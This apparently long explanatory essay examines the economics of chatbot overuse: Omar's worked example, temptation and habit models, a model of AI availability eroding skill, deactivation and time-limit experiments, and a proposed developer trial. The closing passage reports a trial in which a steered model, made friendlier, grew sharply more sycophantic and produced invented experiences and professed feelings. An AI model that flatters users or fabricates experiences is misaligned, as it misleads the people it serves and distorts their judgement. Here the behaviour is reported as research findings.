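Omar still benefits from the chatbot overall. The first hour and a half is worth $2.25 a day to him after accounting for tiredness, and subtracting the 25 cents he loses to overuse leaves $2.00. Deleting the app would prevent the overuse but leave him $2.00 a day worse off.

Overuse and net harm are therefore different. Omar overuses the chatbot because he would be better off with less of it. It does him net harm only if he would be better off with none. A study can show that people spend too long with a chatbot without showing that they should give it up. People who would miss the chatbot may still be overusing it.

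How bad things are depends on the size of the cost that Omar ignores:

| Ignored cost per hour | Actual daily use | Best daily use | Daily loss from overuse | Daily value of the chatbot to Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 hours | 2 hours | $0 | $4.00 |
| $1 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | $0.25 | $2.00 |
| $2 | 2 hours | 1 hour | $1.00 | $0 |
| $3 | 2 hours | 0.5 hours | $2.25 | −$2.00 |

He uses the system for two hours in every row, but the loss grows with the square of the harm he ignores, because greater harm means more excess hours and also makes each of them worse. Doubling the ignored harm therefore quadruples the loss.

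An analyst who trusted Omar's choices would value the chatbot at $4.00 a day whichever row of the table was true. If the ignored cost is $1, that estimate is $2.00 too high, eight times the loss from overuse. The error is larger than the loss because Omar ignores the tiredness during the worthwhile hours as well as during the extra half-hour. An estimate of consumer surplus can therefore be badly wrong even when the loss from overuse is small.

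The table assumes that every hour of chat tires him equally. If he started to tire only after the first hour, his best use would still be an hour and a half and his loss would still be 25 cents, but the chatbot would be worth $3.00 a day. Whether he overuses the chatbot depends on how much the last stretch of chat tires him, but we have to count the tiredness from all of it to tell whether the chatbot does him net harm.

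### Finding the lower line

Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, draw the same two demand curves for soft drinks, one for the demand that shops can observe and one for the demand there would be if drinkers ignored nothing. They distinguish an internality from a health harm. Someone who knows what sugar does to the heart, and enjoys the drink more than they mind the risk, has ignored nothing. A programmer who works until dawn with a coding agent may likewise have already counted the lost sleep. To measure the gap between the curves, a researcher therefore needs to know how much of the harm users ignore, which a list of the product's bad effects doesn't show.

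Researchers can trace the upper line by changing the price and watching what people do, but they have to infer the lower one. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023) describe in *Sin Taxes* how they inferred it for sugary drinks. They predicted how much people would buy if they had a nutritionist's knowledge and complete self-control, then calculated the price rise that would cut actual purchases to that level. This price rise is the ignored cost. For an AI maths assistant, the equivalent benchmark would be students who know how well they do without it and who stick to their plans on a Sunday night.

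*Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) lists three premises behind the standard revealed-preference approach: people are the best judges of their own well-being, each person has one coherent and stable set of preferences, and people choose according to those preferences. The two-line model drops only the third. Because it keeps the second, it faces Infante and colleagues' objection that people may have no stable ranking underneath their mistakes. If Omar has no settled view of how much tomorrow's tiredness matters, no single lower line describes his preferences. The researcher should then calculate the loss for several plausible lines and report the range.

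The model also leaves out why people ignore the cost. Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Congdon (2012) do this deliberately in *A Reduced-Form Approach to Behavioral Public Finance*. They work with the difference between decision utility, which drives a choice, and experienced utility, which is what the person gets from it, without committing to any one psychological explanation. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes a growing body of work that similarly models people's welfare separately from the forces that lead them to choose unwisely. The same triangle therefore applies whether the cause is a craving, a false belief or forgetfulness. But a developer can't use it to work out which of these to fix, or to predict what Omar will be doing in three months.

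### Temptation

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) models the causes of overuse of social media, web browsers and YouTube on smartphones. It defines digital addiction as self-control problems combined with habit formation, and people in the model may misjudge both.

Temptation produces the self-control problem. In the morning, Omar correctly values the evening's chat at 3 − 2*x* dollars an hour. In the evening, he chooses as if each hour carried a bonus of *γ* dollars. If *γ* is 1, he again acts as if the value were 4 − 2*x* and chats for two hours, half an hour more than he would have chosen that morning. This time he remembers the tiredness, but the temptation outweighs it in the moment.

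The bonus affects Omar's choice but doesn't count towards his welfare. Allcott and colleagues thus measure welfare by what people choose in advance rather than in the moment, and anyone who rejects that standard can also reject the loss calculated from it.

### Habit

Habit enters the model as a stock of past use, *s*, much as it does in Becker and Murphy's:

*next period's s = ρ(s + x)*

The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the stock that lasts into the next period, and a larger stock makes each hour of use more appealing. In Omar's example, a period is three weeks, half the stock carries over, and each unit of stock adds $1 to the value of an hour. If he ignores how tonight's chat will affect his habit, he uses the chatbot for 2 hours a day in the first period, 2.5 in the second and about 2.9 in the third, and eventually levels off at 4.

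Without temptation, he would start at 1.5 hours a day and level off at 3. Temptation adds half an hour a day at first and a full hour eventually, because the extra chat builds up the stock, which makes later chat more appealing. A trial that removed temptation for a week or two would miss about half of temptation's long-run effect on him.

Habit formation isn't a harm in itself. Even without temptation, Omar would double his use from 1.5 hours to 3, perhaps because he had learned enough history to have better conversations. Becker and Murphy's rational addict is the special case of this model in which people feel no temptation and take full account of their habits.

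Whether the habit is good for Omar depends on whether the stock helps or harms him directly, besides making chat more appealing. If it does neither, three hours of chat a day are worth $9 to him. If each unit of stock also costs him $4 a day, perhaps in lost fitness and neglected friends, he is $3 a day worse off than if he had never started. He chats for three hours either way, because he doesn't consider the stock when he chooses, so we can't tell from his use whether the habit is good for him.

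Allcott and colleagues couldn't measure this direct effect, so they don't attempt a full welfare analysis. They do calculate the simple triangle, about 22 cents a day for the apps they studied, but they note that after a longer period of lower use people might find more peace of mind or might regret losing touch with friends.

Habits can also do harm by spreading from one task to another. A clerk might start by letting AI format his tables and end up letting it write his performance reviews. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) models this with two tasks. AI helps with one, which is busy-work, and does damage in the other. The strongest version of the model assumes that people use AI for both tasks or for neither. When busy-work takes up part of their time, more of them adopt AI, and habit then makes them use it where it does damage. Few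 people are that rigid, but weaker habits gave similar results.

### Inattention and naivety

Participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment predicted their own habits quite accurately but did little about them in advance. The model has a separate parameter for this inattention, which economists call projection bias. Someone who pays full attention will begin cutting down before a price rise, because a weaker habit will make the higher price easier to bear, while an inattentive person waits until the price goes up.

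Inattention can lead to too much use or too little. If the habit is harming Omar, ignoring it leads him to chat too much. If tonight's effort would make next month's sessions more rewarding, as it might with a language tutor, ignoring the habit leads him to stop too soon.

Naivety means underestimating one's future temptation. Suppose someone asks Omar at breakfast, before he has built up any habit, how long he will chat that evening. He will answer two hours if he foresees all of the temptation and an hour and a half if he foresees none of it. If he foresees half, he will answer an hour and three-quarters, which is 15 minutes too low. Economists can estimate naivety from the size of such errors and how strongly people respond to price.

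In the simplest version of the model, where people choose only for the present, Omar chats for the same length of time whether or not he is naive, but naivety affects whether he wants a daily limit. If he is fully naive, he sees no reason to set one because he expects to stop at the right time anyway, whereas if he is aware of his self-control problem, he may pay for one. Low take-up of a company's time limit therefore doesn't show that its users have no self-control problem, since they may have one they don't foresee.

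One result from the experiment fits the model badly. If habits work as the model assumes, a time limit should reduce use more over time as the old habit fades. Instead, the effect of the limits shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have worn off faster than their habits did, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. This uncertainty affects the model's long-run forecasts but not the evidence that people feel temptation.

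### A cost without any use

So far we have assumed that Omar loses nothing by resisting temptation. If he managed to stop after an hour and a half, he would get the full $2.25. Economists have long considered the possibility that resisting is itself unpleasant, and *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, August 2026) applies this idea to AI. In its model, an AI system can make people worse off merely by being available.

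The model describes a hypothetical junior researcher, here called Mei. In each period she chooses a short-term project, which yields a reward of 1 immediately if it succeeds, or a long-term project, which yields more but only in the next period. She can do either project herself or hand it to an AI agent, which succeeds more often than she does while she is unskilled. She can become skilled by the next period only if she does the work herself. Once skilled, she always succeeds without help.

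Her payoff in a period is

*r(t) − a(T − r(t))² + d r(t+1)*

Here *r(t)* is the average payoff now from the project she chose, and *r(t+1)* is its payoff next period. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much she values the next period compared with this one. *T* is the best immediate payoff available to her, and *a* measures how severe her self-control problem is. The middle term is the cost of resisting the best immediate payoff. It is proportional to the square of the gap between that payoff and the immediate payoff she chose, so doubling the gap quadruples the cost.

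Suppose Mei succeeds 40% of the time by herself and 80% of the time with AI, success on the long-term project is worth 1.5 after discounting, and *a* is 0.45. Before AI arrives, the short-term project is worth 0.4, the best immediate reward available, and choosing it takes no self-control. The long-term project is worth 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6, minus 0.45 × 0.4² for the self-control needed to pass up the immediate reward. That leaves 0.528, so she chooses the long-term project.

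When AI arrives, the best immediate payoff rises to 0.8, and every other option becomes harder to stick to:

| | Short-term, alone | Long-term, alone | Short-term, with AI | Long-term, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 0.400 | 0.528 | – | – |
| AI available | 0.328 | 0.312 | 0.800 | 0.912 |

If Mei keeps working alone, she now does better with the short-term project, 0.328 to 0.312. Fudenberg and Levine call this effect "reversal", in which a worker switches from long-term to short-term work because of an AI system she doesn't use.

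Using the AI would give Mei 0.912, so she leaves it alone only if she cares a good deal about becoming skilled, which would give her 1.05 in every period. With these numbers, *d* must be above about 0.81. The switch lasts for just one period, because any work she does herself makes her skilled in this version of the model, and she then returns to long-term projects. With reversal, she loses the better project for one period and has the strain of resisting, but she still becomes skilled.

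Mei would still have been better off if the AI had never existed. Omar lost out by using a chatbot too much, whereas Mei loses out without using any AI, so her employer's records would show no use. She also makes no mistake, because she correctly weighs every downside, including the effort of using willpower.

### Losing skill and gaining it

If Mei is less patient, with *d* below 0.81 and everything else as before, she hands the long-term project to the AI and stays unskilled. Fudenberg and Levine call this "blowing off". She does better than she would in a world without AI if *d* is below about 0.74, but worse if it is between 0.74 and 0.81. AI may therefore be good for Mei by her own preferences even when her loss of skill counts against it by the standard of objective goods.

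Discouragement happens when AI changes which project a person chooses as well as how they do it. If Mei has a more severe self-control problem, with *a* at 0.8, she still prefers long-term work when AI is unavailable, by 0.472 to 0.4. When AI is available, handing over the short-term project yields 0.8 and handing over the long-term one yields 0.688, so unless she is very patient she gives up long-term work and lets the AI produce quick results.

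The remaining effect, encouragement, works in the opposite direction, with the availability of AI leading a worker to become skilled when she would otherwise have stayed unskilled. It depends on a peculiar feature of the model, that skill makes quick rewards easier to get and therefore harder to resist, so someone with very poor self-control may prefer to stay unskilled. Suppose the discounted long-term payoff and *a* are both raised to 5. Without AI, Mei gets 1.2 a period by doing long-term work unskilled and would get only 1 if she were skilled, so she avoids learning. With AI, she faces temptation even when unskilled, and handing over either project gives her 0.8. If she is patient enough, she therefore becomes skilled and gets 1.

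She has gained a skill, but her welfare has fallen. Encouragement is the least likely of the four effects to matter in practice. With these success rates, it requires *a* to be above 2.5, more than five times the value that was enough for reversal.

### What the results rest on

The reversal depends on the squared term. If the cost of resisting the AI rose in proportion to the gap, an unused AI would make both of Mei's unaided options worse by the same amount, and she would have no reason to switch. She would still be worse off, because an unused AI can lower welfare as long as resisting it has some cost. But it changes which project people choose only if that cost rises more and more steeply as the gap grows.

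The effects on skill depend on two other assumptions. One is that AI beats an unskilled person but not a skilled one. That was a natural assumption for early AI tools, but it becomes less safe as AI improves. If the AI matched a skilled Mei, she would have no reason in the model to acquire the skill. The other is that people learn more by doing the work themselves. Fudenberg and Levine show how much the results depend on the size of this difference. In one of their examples, unaided work always leads to skill, while AI-assisted work leads to it 99% of the time and succeeds nine times as often in the meantime. Workers in that example rightly use the AI, however patient they are.

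Fudenberg and Levine support the claim that delegating hinders learning with a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin. Software engineers who had AI assistance understood and learned less, without working significantly faster, and those who delegated everything lost the most. Fudenberg and Levine also cite work by Bastani and colleagues on school mathematics, where unrestricted AI could lower later exam results but a well-designed AI tutor could raise them. The model has only one kind of AI, so it can't represent the tutor.

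In other research, which Knowledge at Wharton describes, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied learners who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. The learners used it in ways that made the tasks too easy to learn from, and many said they enjoyed the experience less. This resembles blowing off, except that the help these learners chose also seems to have reduced their enjoyment.

The evidence that AI is a temptation is weaker. Fudenberg and Levine cite the self-control problems that Allcott and colleagues found in social media use, along with experiments on reasoning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied "cognitive surrender", which is adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of a test whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. But people may accept an AI's answer because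 checking is tedious or because they believe the answer is right, and in the second case they aren't resisting a temptation.

The most distinctive assumption is that temptation makes people worse off even when they resist it. *Pessimism and Overcommitment* (Ek and Samahita, 2022) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing this. Participants earned 50 cents for each row of blurry Greek letters they copied correctly in 15 minutes, while YouTube videos on subjects they liked played in pop-ups. Beforehand, they could offer up to a dollar for a chance to have the videos removed, and about 40% offered something. A random draw decided whether participants got what they chose, so nearly everyone faced the videos anyway, and most of them resisted.

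Fudenberg and Levine's model predicts that people will pay to remove a temptation they would have resisted. People who underestimate themselves also do this, and Ek and Samahita found evidence of that. About 17% of those who faced the videos had offered more to avoid them than seemed justified, even allowing for the mental strain, and people who offered too much tended to overestimate how much the videos would slow them down. A larger group, 24%, had offered too little. The results are compatible with resistance causing real strain, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. A cleaner test for AI would give some people an assistant that they could use but had good reason not to, give others no assistant, and compare how the two groups worked and felt. Fudenberg and Levine cite no experiment of that kind.

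## Experiments with limits, payments and time away

Researchers have directly measured overuse of social media, and in 2026 a Stanford-led team ran a related experiment on ChatGPT. Experimenters can change how much people use a product by offering them limits, paying them to cut down, or getting them to stop completely, and each design suits a different question.

Suppose someone offers Omar a commitment device, a tool that will close his history chatbot after an hour and a half each evening, starting tomorrow. If he always chats for as long as he means to, he has no use for it. So if he sets the limit, and especially if he pays to keep it, he probably expects to chat too long without it. The drop in his use then gives an estimate of how much his self-control problem adds to it. Naive users, who don't foresee their self-control problem, may turn the tool down, so this design can miss them.

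A temporary payment tests for habit. If someone pays Omar to chat less for three weeks, he will probably do so, but that shows only that he'd like the money. How much he chats after the payments stop is more informative. If he goes straight back to two hours, the break hasn't changed how much he wants to chat. If he stays below two hours, he may have lost some of the habit, or he may have learned that he enjoys his evenings without the chatbot.

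In a deactivation experiment, randomly chosen users give up the product for a time, and researchers compare their mood, sleep or friendships with those of users who keep it. This shows how the product affects the rest of people's lives, but not whether anyone was using it more than they wanted to. Omar, for example, overuses his chatbot but would still be $2.00 a day worse off without it.

### Limits and payments on social media

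The best template is the experiment that Allcott and colleagues ran from March to July 2020 to estimate their model of digital addiction. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phones or social media, and analysed the 1,933 who stayed to the end. Everyone installed an app that recorded what was on their phone's screen every five seconds. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

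The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over a 20-day period, up to $150. That comes to $2.50 for each hour away from the apps. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the control group, so they must have valued much of that time at less than $2.50 an hour. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

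A random 60% of participants, chosen independently of the payments, could set a daily time limit on any app. Limits took effect the next day. Nobody earned anything by setting one, but 89% set a limit tight enough to restrict them, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

To measure how much people valued the limits, the researchers asked them to choose between keeping the tool for three more weeks and taking various sums of money. A few randomly selected participants received what they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool.

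People might also set limits to please the researchers, or because they misunderstand the offer. Carrera and colleagues showed that both can inflate demand for commitment devices. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for weeks instead of accepting a strange contract once, and that those who set tighter limits had also expressed more desire to cut down. 24% of participants also said they valued the payment scheme partly because it would push them to use their phones less, even if they earned less.

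About half the time people saved through limits went to other apps on the same phone. The payments caused no detectable shift to other apps, and the researchers don't know why the two differed. Switching matters even more for chatbots, because a rival chatbot can do nearly the same job. A company that looks only at its own logs could mistake a user's move to a competitor for self-restraint.

Using the apps less did people some good. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits raised the index by only 0.04, which could be chance. On a broader index that also covered signs of addiction, both treatments raised scores two to three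 times as much for people who had wanted to cut down at the start as for those who hadn't.

### How much use comes from self-control problems

Allcott and colleagues use these results and their model to estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day of social media use, or 31% of the total. This is about twice the reduction the limits achieved, because the model also counts habits built up over years of giving in to temptation. The extra minutes are a forecast, and the limits' effect didn't grow over time as the model predicts. But the estimate also assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which probably makes it too low, since many people overrode them.

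The effect of self-control problems varies widely around the average. In a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues estimated it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants (26% in their earlier working paper) and more than 100 minutes a day for 13%.

They calculate the cost of overuse with the same triangle as Omar's. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so each dollar of payment bought about 22 minutes. In their first three weeks the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes, as much as a payment of $1.09 an hour would have done. That is the size of the temptation in dollars, and the loss is

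*½ × $1.09 × (24.3 ÷ 60) ≈ $0.22 a day*

or $4.62 per person over three weeks. It is close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits, which is reassuring because the researchers measured the two in different ways.

Across 254 million American users, the loss is about $20.3 billion a year. The brief compares this with estimates that a single social media platform produces from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus in the United States. So people may overuse social media and still gain from it overall, though the surplus estimates, like the one for Omar, will be too high if people ignore some of the downsides.

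The brief also explains why the results may not apply to other periods or people. The experiment took place at the start of the pandemic, when people were using their phones more than usual, though participants' answers about 2019 suggest that their self-control problems were similar then. Short videos have since spread across the platforms and may be harder to stop watching. The participants weren't typical of American adults, and weighting the sample to be more representative increases the estimated self-control problem.

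Another caveat is that the researchers used the surveys to guide people through setting limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted, and they expect that just offering the tool would have had less effect. In an online game, Acland and Chow found that only about 25% of players used optional limits. The two products differ in other ways, but a company that hides a limit in a settings menu shouldn't expect usage close to 89%.

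The participants were also all adults, with an average age of 34, so the results don't show how teenagers would respond. *Reducing Adolescent Social Media Use* (List, Samek and Song, 2025) describes a registered trial of payments and commitment devices for adolescents that is due to end in December 2027.

### The missing experiment on chatbots

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have offered chatbot users enforceable limits of their own choosing, or paid them by the hour to cut down, so nobody knows what share of chatbot use comes from self-control problems. The 31% figure isn't a reliable estimate for chatbots because it comes from feeds and videos on phones in 2020. Some chatbot use resembles scrolling through a feed, but much of it is closer to looking something up.

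The closest evidence of a self-control problem comes from an experiment with chess students by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*. More than 200 students trained for three months with an AI tutor that gave automatic tips at important moments. A randomly chosen group could also request help at any time, including the best next move. They asked for help sparingly at first, but by the end they were requesting the best move every three or four moves. Their performance improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who got only the automatic tips.

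Students said in interviews that they knew too much help would hurt their learning. Their use of the help button looks like temptation, but the experiment can't separate that from a reasonable wish to stop struggling with a hard position. If students had been able to lock the button before each game, the number who did so would have been a much better measure of temptation.

In *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026), programming students wrote contracts about their own use of AI. The contracts helped most of them make better decisions about when to use it, but some knew what they wanted to do and still couldn't keep it up. Keeping such a contract takes willpower, so it isn't much help to people who have little.

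The evidence on habit is slightly more direct and points the other way. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which some people talked to a companion chatbot and others played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, 40 of 65 word-game players said they had carried on, compared with only 14 of 65 chatbot users. Companion chatbots don't seem to hook everyone who tries them. But, as in the French trial, these people chatted because researchers had assigned them to, so the result is weak evidence about someone like the widower.

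### Giving up Facebook and Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest social media deactivation experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Before the 2020 American election, the researchers paid a random 27% of them to leave the platform for six weeks, and the rest to leave for only the first week.

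Having the control group take a short break too makes the two groups' experiences more alike. If only one group gives something up, its members may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, or may drop out more often.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result is doubtful because it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Both effects are small compared with that of an average psychological intervention, which is 0.27 standard deviations. An earlier trial in which people left Facebook for four weeks found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations.

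People who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. These trials therefore mostly compared one app with others. A complete break from the phone might have had quite different effects.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to AI. Zhao told Dolan in an interview (*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, 2026) that many earlier experiments had got people to start using AI, whereas her team wanted to study the effects of sustained use.

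Between May and July 2026, the researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About 84% said they used it most for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so these weren't mainly people looking for company. A random 306 gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the other 319 did so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

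Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also reported more social support and more frequent contact with people in person, and the gap in daily contacts widened over the two weeks. On average, they didn't report spending significantly more time socialising, though that gap also grew. Time spent working, emotional state and general psychological well-being did not change significantly.

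Two weeks after the break ended, the people who had taken it were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, which they hadn't at the end of the break.

### How far to trust the result

Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the result applies to people willing to do without it for a fairly small payment. The programmer who works until dawn with a coding agent would probably have refused, and the widower might have too. People who refused may depend on AI for income or companionship, and a break could help them more or seriously harm them.

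Only 74.3% of the one-day control group completed the final survey, compared with 85.9% of the two-week group, perhaps because the control group had less money at stake. If the people who left the control group were the ones whose social lives were improving, those who remained would be lonelier than the full group, and the study would overstate the benefit of the break. By a simple calculation, the missing quarter of the control group would have to have improved by about 0.4 standard deviations more than those who stayed to account for the whole effect, which is a lot for two weeks. Zhao and colleagues also got similar estimates when they gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts. Attrition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could easily have changed its size.

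The size of the effect was also uncertain. The researchers had planned for effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations and found one of 0.10. Their figures imply a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the effect could be negligible or large enough to matter. They departed from their registered plan for the main analysis but report that the planned method gave similar estimates.

Participants reported their own loneliness and social contacts, and they knew that they had just spent two weeks without AI. Many will have heard that technology isolates people, which may have influenced their answers. There is a hint of this problem in the trial's data. At the two-week follow-up, people who had taken the long break reported using AI much less than the control group did, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The records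 therefore don't clearly support the self-reports, although fewer people shared their records, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

The loneliness result therefore justifies a larger trial, but it isn't strong enough to support telling anyone to quit. According to the paper, OpenAI helped pay the participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

### Lost company without craving

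Even if the result is right, it isn't evidence that people crave ChatGPT. Some participants wrote that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an AI. People described turning to others in this way in 7.7% of the responses and seeking more company in general in 18.8%, while 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT how to make lentil soup instead of ringing her sister. She gets a good recipe and has no regrets, but she misses ten minutes of gossip that she never thought about. That loss is an internality, although she isn't failing to resist a temptation. A time limit wouldn't help, because the chat took 40 seconds.

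Two other findings fit this explanation better than craving. The break had a larger effect on people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not on those who used AI for more time each day. People may gradually stop asking one another for things even if they spend little time with the chatbot. Two weeks after the break, the groups also did not differ significantly in problematic use. Neither finding rules out craving in some participants, since nobody measured how strongly they felt drawn to ChatGPT or how much they enjoyed it.

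The trial also didn't measure most of what people gained from AI. It recorded how long they worked but not how well, so it can't show whether two weeks without ChatGPT left them better off overall. The trial comes close to establishing a gap under the working rule that two standards of welfare must agree, because people felt less lonely and also spent more time together. But both results come from the same people's answers to the same surveys, so the second adds less evidence than it seems to.

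### A protocol for an AI developer

A developer could combine all three designs in one trial. The version below is for adults who use a chatbot for at least 15 minutes a day in their own time. It leaves out anything they do for an employer. After three weeks of ordinary use, the developer assigns people at random to one of four groups:

1. The control group carries on as before.
2. The limit group goes through a guided set-up and can then set daily limits for 12 weeks.
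3. The payment group earns $5 for each hour below its usual use, for four weeks. At half an hour a day, the $2.50 of the 2020 experiment would pay at most $1.25 a day, which many people would ignore.
4. The time-away group gives up all AI assistants for four weeks at $40 a week.

Everyone in the first three groups also takes one day off. The time away lasts four weeks because the gap in social contact was still widening when the ChatGPT trial ended after two weeks. That leaves eight weeks to see whether participants return to their old habits.

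**Recruitment and dropout.** Before assigning anyone to a group, the developer should ask how much money each person would need to give up AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* uses a similar question about a month without any AI tools. People who refuse $40 a week can still join the first three groups, but the developer should compare the time-away group only with controls who would have accepted it. To limit dropout, the developer could copy the 2020 experiment, which lost under 6% of participants after assignment. Allcott and colleagues, who published their plan in advance, report that they held back most of the payment until the end. Just before the treatments began, they also warned people that quitting later could seriously harm the research, and let them leave then.

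**Outcomes.** Limits and payments provide evidence about choice in advance and habit. The developer can measure felt well-being with an established loneliness scale and a short mood survey. At least one outcome, such as an unaided test of a skill that people use the chatbot for, shouldn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. The developer should also record the tasks that people in the time-away group did badly or abandoned, and everyone's use of rival products. Participants should predict their own use for the next three weeks, because underestimates can reveal naive users. In 2020, people in the control group underestimated their use by about six minutes a day, even straight after a reminder of their recent use.

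**Sample size.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

*15.7 ÷ d²*

people. For an effect of 0.3 that is only about 175, but for an effect of 0.1 it is 1,570, or nearly 2,000 if a fifth of them drop out. At $40 a week for four weeks, a time-away group of 2,000 would cost $320,000. Adjusting for people's scores at the start can reduce the number considerably if those scores predict the later ones well.

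**The rule for reading the result.** The developer should publish this before any results arrive. A reasonable rule for the time-away group uses the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the whole interval lies within 0.1 standard deviations of zero, the trial has found no important effect on that outcome. If the interval extends further but excludes zero, it has found an effect. Otherwise the result is undecided, and nobody may announce that the product is harmless. The developer should also fix in advance how large a fall in use counts for the limits and payments, and then read the groups together:

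| Limits | After the payments end | Time away | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people set them and use falls | Use stays lower | No important effect | Overuse and perhaps a habit, but no sign of net harm on these outcomes |
| Few people set them, and they predict their use well | Use returns to normal | People are less lonely | The chatbot displaces company, and time limits are the wrong remedy |
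| Few people set them, and they underestimate their use | Use stays lower | Undecided | Possibly a self-control problem that users don't foresee |
| Few people set them, and they predict their use well | Use stays lower | People are worse off | Probably a habit that is good for them |

The plan should also specify, before anyone sees the results, how to interpret customer retention. When Acland and Chow offered players limits, sessions became 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent, but players kept playing the game for 5.5% more weeks. A product team might see the extra weeks as a success, while a critic might see them as a trap.

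Outside researchers should make the final decisions about the analysis, because a developer has an interest in the result. For the Facebook and Instagram trials, Meta's researchers worked with unpaid academics who had final authority over the plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

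## Tracking wanting and liking over weeks of AI use

Joan's enjoyment fell from eight to four while she kept opening the chatbot every night. To find out how many people follow this pattern, researchers have to ask each person repeatedly how much they enjoyed the conversation and how strongly they want more. The two-week ChatGPT trial measured neither. The best attempt so far is a British trial that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and race, to talk to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

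After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the AI was from 0 to 100. The likeability and engagingness ratings measured liking. Every Friday, participants also rated statements about attachment. The main measure of wanting was their rating of one of these statements, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

A random half of the participants talked about their health, careers and relationships, while the other half debated British policy. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had just one session with the AI and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

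### Setting the dose

Everyone talked to the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, but Kirk and colleagues set it to one of five strengths of relationship-seeking by changing its internal workings. Written instructions such as "be warm and personal" would have been simpler, but a user can often undo them by asking the model to behave differently.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that the next layer builds on. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one of which tried to build a bond with the user while the other kept its distance. They then searched for a single list of numbers, *v*, that made the bonding replies more likely when they added it at one layer and the distant replies more likely when they subtracted it. During the trial, the model ran with

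*adjusted state = original state + λv*

where *λ* was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual. At 1 its replies were full of jokes, professed feelings, invented experiences and interest in the user, and at −1 they were cold and formal.

The method worked well. In a pilot, 297 people rated the model as more sociable and human-like at each higher setting, and barely less coherent. Requests such as "act more like a tool" moved the steered model's relationship-seeking score by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on written instructions. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a *λ* of 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already somewhat friendly.

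The model also became more sycophantic as it became friendlier, with its score on sycophancy tests rising from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, across a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. People who got a friendlier model in the trial therefore probably got a more flattering one too, and the trial can't show which quality they responded to.

### What happened over four weeks

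Kirk and colleagues mostly compare the friendly models, set to 0.5 or 1, with the cold models, set to −0.5 or −1.

| Rating, 0 to 100 | Friendly minus cold, average | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No clear change |
| Sadness at parting | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with friendly models |
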